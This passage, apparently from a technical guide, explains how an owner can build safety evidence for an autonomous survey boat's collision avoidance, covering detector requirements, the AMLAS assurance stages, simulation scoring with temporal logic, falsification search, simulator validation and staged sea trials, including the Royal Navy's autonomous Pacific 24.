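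The formula assumes that the danger is over when the manoeuvre ends, although a faster vessel may continue to gain on the boat. The earlier method, used for the head-on branch, allows for this. With the same tracking and decision times and a 15-second turn, it also gives about 1.8 km, but the close match is partly luck. At 25 knots the formula gives 2,030 m and the earlier method gives 2,220 m, so the owner should use the longer distance for the fastest vessel the claim covers. (The earlier figure of 2,040 m allowed only 10 seconds for tracking.)

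If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about a metre at a distance of 1.8 km, so an open boat 2 m wide, seen bow-on, is only two pixels wide. A lens with a 10-degree view would make it 12 pixels wide, but the autonomous vessel would need six such cameras to cover the same arc. Training cannot recover detail that the camera did not record, so the owner should do this calculation before paying for detection tests.

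### From a distance to evidence about a network

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, connects a system requirement like this one to the development of the network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages.

| Stage | Work on the survey boat's detector | Evidence produced |
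|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide how much of the detection task the network must perform | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| Requirements | Turn them into measurable properties of the network's output | The requirements, with results of expert review or simulation |
| Data | Gather and label pictures for development, internal testing and verification | Data requirements and their justification; a log of how the team produced the data; results of checks |
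| Learning | Train candidate networks and choose one | A log of design decisions; internal test results |
| Verification | Test the chosen network on pictures its developers have not seen | Results for each requirement; a log of how the pictures stayed hidden |
| Deployment | Connect the network to the boat's cameras, computer and tracker | Integration test results; a log of erroneous behaviour |

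Each stage also produces part of the safety argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is poor. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, reports that AMLAS produces 34 evidence artefacts.

At the scoping stage, Hawkins and colleagues allow other, non-learned equipment to reduce what is required of the network. If the radar and the camera detector each miss 2% of approaching vessels and fail independently, both miss the same vessel in 4 encounters out of 10,000, which is exactly the allowance. But suppose each misses 11% in rough water and 1% otherwise, and a tenth of encounters happen in rough water. Each still misses 2% on average, but they now fail together in 13 encounters out of 10,000. The owner therefore has to run both sensors during the same approaches and measure how often they fail together.

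Redundant components give less protection when they make the same mistakes. For example, two networks trained on the same images would probably miss the same kayak. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) recommends components that differ in their development teams, training data, labelling rules or sensors.

In an example for cars, Hawkins and colleagues start with the requirement that the car identify pedestrians when it is 50 m from a crossing. From this they derive limits on the network's output, including a position error of at most 5 pixels and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in reporting whether a person is present. The survey boat's owner cannot simply copy those limits. From a camera 4 m above the water, the waterline of a boat 1.8 km away is only about two pixels below the horizon in the 60-degree view, so a 5-pixel error could place the waterline above the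 horizon. The camera can still supply a bearing, but the radar has to supply the distance.

The image data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevance depends partly on the camera's position, which rules out most pictures taken from a ship's bridge or a drone. The labels must also be accurate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms when three eye specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of a majority vote. At sea, an annotator may overlook the same distant kayak as the network, so the miss never appears in the results. Using a test craft with its own satellite positioning receiver avoids this problem.

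The people who gather the verification pictures try to make the network fail, and they keep the pictures from the developers, who might otherwise fix those particular failures without fixing the general weakness. Mathematical proof can supplement the tests but may show little about the network's performance at sea. Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving the network gives one picture the same label when the pixel values change by less than 0.06 does little to show how it performs in rain.

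AMLAS takes the allocated safety requirements as correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. If the 1.8 km figure is wrong, even flawless AMLAS documents will support the wrong distance. Barker and colleagues add that the method is still evolving, that its developers have not tailored it to the highest integrity levels, and that it concentrates on failures specific to machine learning. Their criticism supports using AMLAS within a broader safety process, as Hawkins and colleagues intend.

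### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a supplier tests the detector on 10,000 pictures of vessels. In 9,500 of them the vessel is large and less than 1 km away, and the detector finds 99% of these vessels. The other 500 show small craft about 1.8 km away, and the detector finds 40% of them. The supplier can truthfully report that the detector finds 96% of vessels, although it misses most of the craft that matter for the distance requirement.

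An average also gives every mistake the same weight. If the detector labels a buoy as a boat, the survey boat may make an unnecessary detour, but the reverse mistake could make the planner treat a moving vessel as stationary. Lowering the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would probably help the detector find more kayaks, but it would also make it mistake more waves for vessels, and a boat that keeps swerving around waves is hard for other mariners to predict. The owner therefore needs limits on both false alarms and misses.

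To support the 1.8 km requirement, the results should show how often the boat confirms a track before the target comes within that distance, separately for each type of target, kind of light and sea state. A detection at 800 m counts as a failure, whatever the detector's confidence score. Five distance bands, six target types, four kinds of light and four sea states make 480 combinations. About 150 separate approaches without a failure would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 2%, so testing every combination this way would take 72,000 approaches.

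Nobody will test that many combinations. TR 5469 describes pairwise coverage, which reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of conditions appear together at least once. For the survey boat, this could take as few as 30 combinations. They might include a wooden boat in low sun, low sun in steep waves, and a wooden boat in steep waves, but never all three conditions together. Hawkins and colleagues warn that ordinary development data is also likely to lack such combinations of difficult conditions. The owner should therefore use the hazard analysis to choose the worst combinations and test those heavily, even if the rest receive only pairwise coverage.

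Published scores for detectors on other vessels are a weak substitute for these tests. An owner can use them to choose between products, but they support the claim about the survey boat only if its cameras, mounting height, targets and waters are similar to those in the published tests.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Persistent misses are more dangerous than isolated ones, because a vessel missed in one frame may be detected in the next. Suppose the tracker processes one frame a second and confirms a track after at least 12 detections in 20 frames. Two detectors each find a vessel in 80% of frames. The first misses frames at random, so it fails to confirm a track in about 1% of approaches. The second detects four out of five vessels in every frame but never detects the fifth, perhaps because its hull is the colour of the sea. It therefore fails in 20% of approaches, ten times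 its 2% allowance.

The per-frame average cannot distinguish these detectors, so the owner should report the share of approaches in which the boat confirmed a track in time, and the longest run of missed frames in each approach. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, with the same glare and spray on the lens, so 1,000 frames of one yacht are evidence about one approach. If those frames were split between the training and test sets, the test set would contain near-copies of pictures the network had learned from. Whole approaches, and preferably whole days, should go into one set or the other.

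### Unfamiliar objects and conditions

TR 5469 states that "what is not in the data cannot be learned." A detector trained to recognise ships, buoys and waves has no label for a half-submerged container, and may report it as a wave or miss it. A high confidence score would not rule out such a mistake, because the detector's makers calibrated the scores, if at all, on familiar objects.

A detector may encounter familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. ISO and IEC use "data drift" for a change in the inputs after training. A detector trained on summer pictures may do worse in low winter sun, and a replacement camera with different colours can have a similar effect on every picture. "Concept drift" means that the right response to an input has changed. If a faster ferry starts to use the route, a picture of a ferry 2 km away may look the same as before, but the vessel may need to turn earlier.

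The owner cannot test the detector on every unfamiliar object, but can test it on some. The developers could leave all paddleboards and rowing boats out of the training data, then measure how often the network still reports them as obstacles. Other tests could use floating debris, unusual paintwork or a camera with a damaged lens. These tests should count "unknown obstacle" as a success, because the boat can keep 500 m away from an object without identifying it. That label would not be enough to follow the collision regulations, under which a power-driven vessel generally gives way to one under sail.

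Tests with unfamiliar objects support a claim only about the kinds of objects the owner tried, and the next strange object may be of another kind. A runtime monitor may be able to detect that the pictures no longer resemble the training data, but the owner needs separate evidence that the monitor works. Rare objects can easily be added in simulated pictures, provided the owner can show that the network responds to them as it does to real ones. Where evidence is still limited, the owner can narrow the conditions that the claim assumes. If the tests include no winter pictures, for example, the boat could work unsupervised only from May to September until the owner has collected some.

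## Evidence from simulation

The head-on branch allows the planner to give a wrong or late order in at most 2 encounters out of 10,000. At 20 encounters a day for 150 days a year, the survey boat would need more than three years just to meet 10,000 vessels, and most of them would not be head-on. A computer that takes ten seconds per encounter can run the same number in 28 hours, including near-collisions that nobody would stage with real boats. (The boat's figures remain illustrative.)

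### How a simulated test works

For each run, the owner chooses a combination of conditions within the operational envelope and places the other vessels. The planning and control software that the owner intends to release then runs against simulated traffic and sensors, and the simulator moves the hull in response to the software's rudder and throttle orders. A program scores the run, and a search program may use the score to choose the next encounter. At the end, the owner states which parts of the envelope the tests covered.

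In *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (2020), DNV GL proposes a test system with a "digital twin", meaning mathematical models of the ship with all its sensors and actuators, and a virtual world that supplies the weather, geography and traffic. A test management system generates the encounters and evaluates the results.

Co-simulation connects sealed programs that exchange only inputs and outputs, so it can include a planner whose supplier may not want to hand over the source code. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) build their simulated ship this way in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, with separate modules for the hull, machinery, rudder, wind and current. The modules exchange data only at fixed moments. If the survey boat and a 25-knot vessel close at 18 m a second and the modules exchange data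 once a second, the distance between the vessels can change by 18 m before the planner receives an update. The test report should therefore state the interval between exchanges.

### Turning a collision rule into a score

Nobody can watch 10,000 runs, so a program has to decide which ones passed. Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as distance or heading. Its main operators are "always" and "eventually", which engineers combine with "and", "or" and "not". Besides a pass or fail, it gives each run a robustness, the margin by which the run met or missed the requirement. For "always at least 500 m away", the robustness is

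ρ = (minimum distance during the run) − 500 m.

If the boat must stay at least 500 m away, a run in which it passes at 620 m scores +120 m, and one in which it passes at 430 m scores −70 m. A requirement that must "always" hold is scored at the worst moment of the run, and one that must "eventually" hold is scored at the best. Requirements joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores, and those joined by "or" get the higher. "Not" reverses the sign.

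The COLREGs also want an avoiding turn to be early and readily apparent to the other vessel. For a head-on encounter, the survey boat's owner could write

head-on → F[0, t₁] (Δψ ≥ 30°),

where the arrow means "if, then", F means "eventually", Δψ is the boat's change of course to starboard, and t₁ is the moment the other vessel comes within 1,500 m. The 1,500 m stands for "early" and the 30 degrees for "readily apparent". If the boat has turned 42 degrees by t₁, the run scores +12 degrees. If it has turned 24 degrees, the run scores −6, even if the boat turns much further a few seconds later. The run must satisfy the distance formula as well, because a boat that turned only 30 degrees at 1,500 m would pass about 220 m from a 25-knot vessel.

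Metres and degrees cannot be compared directly, so a program that combines the two scores needs a common unit. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) converts margins into time by dividing them by the vessel's maximum speed, turning rate or acceleration. For a vessel with a maximum speed of 10 knots and a maximum turning rate of 8 degrees a second, +120 m becomes 23 seconds and +12 degrees becomes 1.5 seconds, so the turn came much closer to failing than the distance did.

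As with contracts, a run in which the "if" part of a rule is never true counts as a pass, which raises the compliance rate. Müller and colleagues trained a controller by trial and error on random two-vessel encounters, then tested it on 10,000 more. It complied with their give-way rules in 95.7% of all runs, but in only 78.3% of the runs in which a rule applied, which were 21% of the total. The owner should therefore report the compliance rate for runs in which a rule applied, along with the number of those runs.

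### Which terms resist formalisation

*Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at DNV, covers the rules most fully. It gives formulas for Rules 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17, with scores scaled from −1 to 1. It defines a "readily apparent" alteration by a minimum change of course and of speed. If the ship makes several small alterations, only the first counts, which suits a rule that discourages making them in series.

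Rule 17 is harder because a stand-on vessel must first hold its course, then may act, and finally must act. Pedersen and colleagues separate these stages by the time left until the closest point of approach. In their example, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre when seven minutes remain and must manoeuvre when five remain, and the other ship should never come within two minutes. They also set minimum distances, because a ship overtaking slowly can be very close while still several minutes away. They describe all these limits as examples to adjust for the vessel and the place.

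They list "safe speed", "ample time", "readily apparent" and "safe distance" as ambiguous, but each at least refers to something measurable. For safe speed, they lower the permitted maximum as visibility, traffic or distance from shore gets worse, but somebody still has to choose how to weight each factor. "The ordinary practice of seamen" is harder because no sensor reading corresponds to it.

Even apparently exact terms vary between test programs. Hake and colleagues count an encounter as head-on when the other ship is up to 10 degrees off the bow. Frey, Kargén and Varró (2025), in *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, limit the bow sector to 5 degrees on each side. A ship 7 degrees to starboard is therefore head-on in the first program but in the starboard sector in the second, so the two could score the same manoeuvre against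 different rules.

Pedersen and colleagues test their formulas on a ship that meets one vessel head-on while another crosses from its port side. The ship has to turn for the first and hold its course for the second, and neither of the other vessels manoeuvres. When the ship only turns to starboard, it passes too close behind the crossing vessel and scores −0.02 on Rule 2, −0.13 on Rule 8 and −1.00 on Rule 17 for that encounter. When it makes a full circle and then turns, it scores 1.00, 0.01 and 1.00 on the same rules.

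The circle kept the ships apart, but the perfect score for Rule 17 is odd because a ship that circles is not keeping its course and speed. The formula permits a manoeuvre once the other ship is near enough, which may explain the score. An officer on the crossing vessel would still have had trouble predicting what the circling ship would do next.

### Choosing the encounters

The first test cases to simulate come from the hazard analysis. They cover only dangers somebody has thought of, so the owner also needs a way to find others.

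The obvious method is a grid, which tries every combination of a few values for each condition. With ten values for each of eight conditions, such as the other vessel's speed, its course and the wave height, a grid has 100 million encounters. At ten seconds each, they would take one computer 32 years to simulate. A coarser grid is quicker but can miss a narrow range of values in which the boat fails.

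Random sampling avoids regular gaps, but a small sample can leave large areas empty by chance. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* uses Sobol sequences, which spread the samples more evenly, and then applies predefined rules to keep the hazardous encounters. This filtering saves a lot of computing, but if the rules were based only on the vessels' original courses, they would discard any encounter that was harmless until the autonomous vessel made an unnecessary turn.

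Samples spread evenly across the envelope also don't match the real mix of encounters, so the owner has to weight the results by how often each kind of encounter occurs in real traffic. If the boat fails only when it meets vessels faster than 15 knots, and these make up half the simulated traffic but 5% of the real traffic, a raw failure rate of 1 in 400 becomes a weighted rate of 1 in 4,000.

Recorded traffic already has the right proportions, at least for vessels that broadcast their positions. Many kayaks and small yachts do not, so they are missing from the records. Dangerous encounters are also rare in the data. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) proposes a generative AI framework that turns recorded tracks into dangerous encounters for testing. Replayed ships also cannot react to the boat, so they follow their recorded tracks even if it turns across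 their bows.

Test scenarios can also come from past accidents. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) builds tests from collision cases. These tests are worth running because an owner would struggle to explain why a vessel repeated a known accident. However, accidents between crewed ships mostly involve situations where people make mistakes, and software may fail in different situations.

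The last method, adaptive search, uses the score of each run to choose the next. If the robustness falls to +60 m with a 20-knot vessel and to +25 m with a 22-knot vessel, the search tries 24 knots. This method is often called falsification because it aims to find one run that breaks the requirement. The resulting tests can be much harder than random ones. In a study by Müller and colleagues, a randomly trained controller complied in 78.3% of the random encounters where a rule applied, but in only 35.9% of encounters that a search had produced.

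Controllers trained on such encounters complied with the collision rules in at least 71.7% of the difficult ones. But in the random tests, they reached their destination in only 44% to 47% of runs, compared with 75% for the original controller. Tests that scored only compliance with the collision rules would not have revealed this drop.

The owner should keep the results of searching and sampling separate. A search that finds 40 failures in 1,000 runs does not show a failure rate of 4%, because it selects scenarios likely to cause failures. Finding no failures is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how good the search was. The claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 encounters needs a separate random sample, drawn or weighted to match the traffic the boat will meet.

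### Estimating the score between tests

*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, by Torben and colleagues, presents a search that also estimates the scores of encounters that nobody has run. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth surface through known results. At every other point, the model gives an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty.

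The tester first writes a requirement in temporal logic and chooses the quantities that describe an encounter, with a range for each. After a few simulations, the model estimates the robustness across these ranges. The program runs the next simulation where the estimate is low or the uncertainty is high, updates the model and repeats. It stops when a run breaks the requirement, or when the model predicts, at a confidence level chosen beforehand, that every encounter within the ranges meets it.

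The arithmetic is simple when only one quantity varies and the program has made one run. Let x be the other vessel's speed, and suppose the run at speed x₁ gave a robustness of ρ₁. The estimate μ and its standard deviation σ at any other speed are

μ(x) = m + r(ρ₁ − m)

σ(x) = s√(1 − r²)

r = exp(−(x − x₁)² / 2ℓ²).

Here m and s are the estimate and standard deviation before any test, and r measures how closely the score at x should follow the score at x₁. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly r falls as the difference between the speeds grows. Suppose that m = 0, s = 200 m and ℓ = 5 knots for the survey boat, and that it passes a 15-knot vessel at 620 m, so ρ₁ is +120 m. A cautious tester looks at the estimate minus two standard deviations.

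| Other vessel's speed | Estimated robustness | Standard deviation | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 knots (tested) | +120 m | 0 m | +120 m |
| 17 knots | +111 m | 77 m | −43 m |
| 20 knots | +73 m | 159 m | −245 m |
| 25 knots | +16 m | 198 m | −380 m |

The model predicts that the boat will pass at every speed in the table, but so far only the prediction for the tested speed is certain. The next run should use a 25-knot vessel, where the cautious estimate is lowest. Each run reduces the uncertainty at nearby speeds, and testing can stop once the cautious estimate is above zero at all speeds from 15 to 25 knots.

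Torben and colleagues tried the method on the collision avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. They wrote requirements for safe distance, completion of the mission and compliance with the COLREGs. The method completed verification in a feasible time and found failures that would have been difficult to detect by hand or by running every combination.

The model's confidence estimates depend on the score changing smoothly with the inputs. A planner can break that assumption, because a tiny change in the input may send the boat to the other side of an obstacle. Suppose the boat fails only when the two courses differ by between 169.8 and 170.2 degrees, where the software switches between "head-on" and "crossing". Tests at 165 and 175 degrees could both score +100 m, and a model with a long length scale would then give high-confidence predictions for every angle between them. The owner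 should place extra runs on both sides of every threshold in the software, regardless of the model's output.

The number of runs also climbs steeply with the number of quantities. If six runs are enough for one quantity, a similar spacing over six quantities takes 46,656 runs. The method needs fewer runs where margins are wide, but it still suits a handful of quantities better than a full description of a busy coast. "95% confident that every encounter passes" is a statement about the fitted model, not a failure rate for traffic on the route.

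### Using other ships to search for failures

Adaptive stress testing uses rewards to train a search program to cause a failure by controlling something that can disturb the vessel, such as the other ships. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel use it in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* to study the collision avoidance system of an autonomous ferry. In the standard form of the method, the program receives a reward for a collision, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the ships missed each other if the run ends without one. At each step, it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the action it chose for the other ship.

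That last term keeps the search from relying on implausible behaviour. A gentle drift with a probability of 0.5 loses 0.7 points, while a violent turn with a probability of 0.01 loses 4.6. The program therefore searches for the most likely way to cause a collision, provided the probabilities are realistic. If the owner's model assigns a very low probability to a late turn by a ferry, the search will tend to miss accidents caused by late turns.

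Early versions for ships changed the other vessel's acceleration at short, regular intervals, and that vessel could end up chasing the ship under test. Sitorus and colleagues instead have the other vessel follow waypoints. The program can choose a new waypoint only when the vessel has reached the previous one, and each waypoint must take the vessel nearer its destination. The first version of this waypoint method found near-collisions but no collisions.

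The new version controls several ships. It also stores its past observations, because sealed modules do not expose their full internal state. In the experiments, it worked across different kinds of encounter, and the researchers could also make it work against another version of the collision avoidance system. Sitorus and colleagues state that such a search does not prove a system correct.

The other ships in a simulation have to behave as the claim assumes. The survey boat's claim covers encounters with vessels that break the COLREGs but not with vessels that pursue it, so a collision with a pursuer would not refute the claim. Müller and colleagues require the other vessel to obey the rules that apply to it, which makes it easier to attribute a failure to the controller but would leave out many of the encounters the boat's claim covers. They also use only two vessels, because adding more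 can easily force the controller to break at least one rule. The survey boat may meet up to four vessels, so its owner cannot leave these conflicts out. The owner could require the boat to keep its distance in such encounters and define in advance which rule takes priority.

### Small variations and sudden changes of decision

The owner can repeat each encounter, say 300 times, and vary only the random inputs, such as radar noise, missed camera detections and gusts. The repeated runs can show whether a small disturbance changes the boat's decision, which a single run cannot.

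Suppose that in one crossing encounter the boat turns to starboard in every run and passes at 590 to 650 m, with an average of 620 m. In another, it turns to starboard in 282 of 300 runs and passes at about 625 m, but in the other 18 it turns to port and passes at about 530 m, for an overall average of 619 m. Every run meets the 500 m claim and the averages are almost identical, but the boat is much less predictable in the second encounter.

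As well as distances, the scoring program has to record decisions, such as which side the boat passes on, when it first turns and how many times it reverses a turn. If the results split into separate groups, engineers can change one input at a time until they find the cause, which might be a bearing close to the limit for "head-on" or a detection score close to 0.5. If the boat switches to a different decision in 1% of runs, 300 repeats give a 95% chance of seeing the switch at least once.

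Some switches may be harmless. If the boat settles on a side while the other vessel is still 2 nautical miles away, nobody aboard that vessel will know that the boat nearly chose the other side. A reversal during an encounter is much worse, so the owner might allow none once the other vessel is within a nautical mile. The engineers should also run a few encounters twice with identical random inputs. If the results differ, the software or the test equipment is adding variation.

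Costello and Xu (2023), in *Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance*, base a proposal for the US Navy on bounded variation. They accept that a vessel's behaviour may not be exactly predictable from its inputs, and use the COLREGs to set limits on it. The vessel is free until it meets a situation in which the rules require action. They derive a specification from the rules, check it mathematically using formal methods, and then test the resulting protocol on encounters used to certify human operators.

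The protocol would also have prevented a fatal collision involving a US Navy ship, according to the paper. That is a reasonable check, but one accident with known circumstances is weak evidence of how the protocol would perform in another. The protocol covers only encounters with one other vessel, in good visibility and far from land, so it would need a lot more work before it suited a survey boat near a busy coast.

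### Whether the simulator can be trusted

All of these results come from a simulated boat, so the owner needs a separate claim that the simulator is accurate enough for this use. For example, the claim could be that simulated passing distances are within 65 m of those measured at sea in 95% of matched encounters. A general claim that the simulator is realistic would be as hard to test as a claim that the boat is predictable.

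To check the simulator against reality, the owner runs encounters at sea and records the wind, waves, current, sensor data and both vessels' tracks. Engineers then recreate each encounter in two stages. First, they feed the recorded rudder and throttle orders into the simulator and compare the hull's path with the measured one. This checks the model of the boat without involving the planning software. Then they let the planning software steer and compare when the boat turns, which way it goes and how close it passes with what happened at sea. They should keep some trials aside when adjusting the simulator, because a match with the tracks used to adjust it doesn't show that it can predict others.

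Suppose simulated passing distances exceed measured ones by 25 m on average, with a standard deviation of 20 m. A vessel that passes at 530 m in simulation may then pass closer than 500 m at sea. If the owner allows for the average error and two standard deviations, a simulated run must show a distance of at least 565 m to meet the 500 m minimum. Runs between 500 and 565 m are inconclusive, and the owner can repeat some of them at sea.

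A simulator that reproduces a calm-water turn almost perfectly can still be wrong in a steep sea, where waves slow the turn and tilt the cameras. Müller and colleagues simulate a vessel with only a position, heading, speed and turning rate, and they include no wind or waves. Their simulation is adequate for comparing training methods, but not for showing that a particular boat turns in time.

If a simulated detector misses 20% of frames at random, the simulated vessel can still confirm a track on a sea-coloured hull. A real detector may miss that hull in every frame, so the real vessel would never get the track. Engineers can reduce this error by inserting recorded sequences of misses from sensor trials into the simulation. If the simulator sends perfect tracks straight to the planner, the results support claims about the planner only.

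**Other vessels.** Simulated ships often hold a straight course whatever the boat does. If the boat wrongly turns to port in front of an approaching ferry, a simulated ferry that holds its course may pass clear, while a real one that correctly turns to starboard would close the gap. The owner should run the important encounters with several behaviours from the other vessel, including no reaction, a correct turn and a late turn.

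The simulator is validated only for the conditions in which someone has compared its output with observations at sea. A coverage statement should list those conditions next to the number of runs.

| Condition | Claimed range | What the simulations covered (illustrative) | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vessel's speed | Up to 25 knots | Whole range, with extra runs above 20 knots | Nothing known |
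| Wave height | Up to 1.5 m | Whole range | Sea trials to check the simulator above 1 m |
| Vessels nearby | Up to four | 40,000 runs with one or two; 5,000 with three or four | A dense search with three or four |
| Breaches of the COLREGs | Any except deliberate pursuit | Late turns, wrong turns and no action | Erratic changes of speed |
| Sensor errors | Any that pass the self-checks | Recorded misses from summer trials | Low winter sun |

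The owner can close a gap by adding evidence or by narrowing the claim. For instance, limiting the boat to 1 m waves immediately removes the second gap.

### The work left for human testers

In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) examine what automatic testing leaves for people to do. They note that there are too many possible encounters for human testers to process, and that the qualitative terms in the COLREGs are hard to score automatically. They also describe a "long tail" of situations. Some will come up within months of operation, while others may happen once in a hundred years, so at some point somebody has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

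According to Vasanthan and colleagues, testers set up and monitor the automatic process, examine its overall results, check individual runs and add encounters of their own. They may choose these encounters from accident reports, risk assessments or weaknesses they have already noticed. Through this work, they learn where the system performs poorly and how much confidence to place in it. Vasanthan and colleagues argue that testers take on some of the responsibility navigators used to have, and therefore need better methods and tools.

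The argument is sensible, but the paper reports no experiment measuring how many scoring errors human testers catch. All four authors work for DNV, which has an interest in expert testing. But DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes a project to develop a large-scale automatic testing tool as well, so the company is not simply defending the old way of working.

Random spot checks are a poor use of a tester's time. If the program has wrongly passed 1% of 10,000 runs, a tester who watches 50 at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing one of them. It is more effective to watch runs that score just above zero, runs in which two rules conflict, and runs with manoeuvres that are unusual for that type of encounter. The run in which the ship made a full circle would meet all three criteria.

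For the survey boat, experienced watchkeepers could view these runs from the other vessel's bridge without seeing the score. They would say where they expected the boat to go and whether its manoeuvre was reasonable. If several objected to a run that the program had passed, the owner would have to change the formula and rescore all the earlier runs. If they disagreed with one another, the owner should report the disagreement to the assessor, since no formula can settle it.

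## Evidence from sea trials and time in service

However good the simulator, Baker and Balfour hold that only live trials expose the software to the disorder of the real sea. Sea trials are slow, though. The survey boat might manage a dozen staged encounters in a day, so the owner cannot afford to waste any on trials that the boat was bound to pass. (All the boat's figures are still illustrative.)

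### Designing a trial that the boat can fail

Rokseth and colleagues specify each test by its aim, setup, execution and acceptance criterion. For the survey boat's head-on trial, the aim is to check that it passes at least 500 m from a vessel approaching at 25 knots. The setup consists of the released software, a hired trial boat with its own crew, and waves near the permitted maximum. The two boats start 3 nautical miles apart and approach each other on parallel tracks 100 m apart. If the survey boat does nothing, it passes at 100 m and fails the trial without causing a collision.

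The owner repeats a fixed set of encounters. In each, the survey boat must keep 500 m away and must not reverse a turn once it has begun.

| Encounter | What the trial boat does | What the survey boat must also do |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Holds its course at 25 knots | Turn at least 30 degrees to starboard before the trial boat is within 1,500 m |
| Crossing from starboard | Holds its course and speed | Give way early and pass behind |
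| Crossing from port | Gives way and passes 600 m behind | Keep its course within 5 degrees and its speed within 1 knot |
| Crossing from port, no action | Holds its course and speed | Hold on until the trial boat is a nautical mile away, then act without turning to port |
| Being overtaken | Passes 600 m to one side | Keep its course and speed |

The third and fifth encounters test whether the boat avoids unnecessary maneuvers. A boat that swerves whenever its radar detects something could pass the first two encounters but would fail these.

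The owner and the assessor have to agree on the criteria before the first run. Otherwise, if the boat passes too close, at 480 m, someone could blame a gust and propose discarding the run. They should also agree on what makes a run invalid, such as a failed data logger or waves above the limit, and apply that rule before anyone looks at the distance. They need a rule for repeats too, because if the boat fails 20% of its runs and the owner may repeat each failed run once and report only the second result, the report will show only 4% of the encounters as failures.

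The survey boat's own tracks cannot reliably show whether it passed, because an error in its tracking software would affect both its behaviour and its score. Each vessel therefore carries a separate satellite positioning receiver and logger. The receivers measure the distance between the antennas, but the claim is about the distance between the hulls. With antennas amidships on two 12 m boats, the hulls can be 12 m closer than the antennas. If each position may also be 2 m out, the measured distance must be at least 516 m to guarantee a pass. The clocks must also agree, because a one-second error shifts the recorded position of a 25-knot vessel by 13 m.

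### From a crew on board to nobody watching

The owner can remove people from the trials in stages:

1. Two people ride on the boat in water cleared of other traffic, while it completes 60 staged encounters.
2. The boat repeats the 60 encounters with nobody on board and an operator watching from ashore.
3. The boat works on its coastal route among ordinary traffic, still with an operator watching.
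4. The boat runs unsupervised, at first only in daylight and light traffic.

A crew of two is realistic for the first stage. Baker and Balfour explain that the procedures for their boat required one person on board to press the emergency stop and a second in case the first fell overboard or was injured.

The limits at each stage depend on how much the previous stage established. After 60 encounters without a failure, the boat could still plausibly fail in up to 4.9% of encounters (formula below), so the second stage might contain three failures. That is tolerable when the only other vessel is a trial boat on an offset track. After 120 encounters without a failure, the figure is 2.5%, which at 20 encounters a day would be one failure every two days among the public. An operator therefore has to watch throughout the third stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical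 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that researchers on self-driving cars have formalised this kind of staged release as "confidence bootstrapping".

The claim about the survey boat covers encounters in which nobody is commanding it, so supervised encounters count as evidence if the supervisor does nothing. When the supervisor takes over, the safest rule is to record a failure unless a replay of the sensor data shows that the boat would have kept its distance. Without such a rule, the record could show no failures even if the supervisor regularly had to step in to prevent them.

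### The Royal Navy's Pacific 24

The best-documented British case is the Royal Navy's autonomous Pacific 24. NavyX, the navy's unit that tests new technology, fitted a standard Pacific 24 Mk4 boat with an autonomy package. In October 2023, the Naval Authority and Technology Group certified the boat for Degree 3 on the IMO's autonomy scale, but only for experiments within a predefined area.

Baker and Balfour contrast the certification of uncrewed craft with that of a Type 23 frigate. The frigate may carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots, in seas up to sea state 9, for military operations in general. They report that certifiers approve uncrewed craft only for specific tasks at predetermined speeds and ranges, and focus much more on what the vessel will not do.

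The demonstrations caused particular difficulty because the regulators who came to watch had no criteria of their own. The navy's experiments team had a trial plan with set manoeuvres and success criteria, but it had written the plan to inform its own autonomy programme. Baker and Balfour compare the demonstration to an exam without fixed objectives. They add that a small boat is cheap enough to run repeatedly until the certifiers are content. This is practical, but with unlimited repeats even a mediocre boat will eventually perform well.

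The class certificate filled few of the gaps. According to Baker and Balfour, a Lloyd's Register certificate for unmanned marine systems deals mainly with basic functions, such as whether the vessel starts and stops on command. It does not cover how far the vessel travels before it stops, or how far away it can positively identify an object. The boat also needed a Workboat Code certificate for matters such as structure and stability. Many naval certifiers would not accept the unmanned-systems certificate as significant evidence, although Baker and Balfour think it would be much stronger evidence if it included stopping distances. They concede that classification societies have no long accident record for uncrewed craft, and that a workboat code would not suit a 300 m container ship.

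Their main complaint is that certifiers ask more of uncrewed vessels than of crewed ones. To address this, they propose minimum benchmarks based on a vessel's size and purpose, with room for engineering judgement. They also want regulators to accept more risk to experimental boats in controlled areas, where a failure may destroy equipment but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Although they object to how the navy divided responsibility, they conclude that the Platform Authority should provide evidence that the system behaves predictably without direct operator control.

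The 2023 certificate did not establish that the vessel behaves predictably without direct operator control, because Degree 3 assumes that somebody ashore is in control. The case is useful mainly as a warning to applicants against staging demonstrations before anyone has decided what they must show.

### The regulator's side

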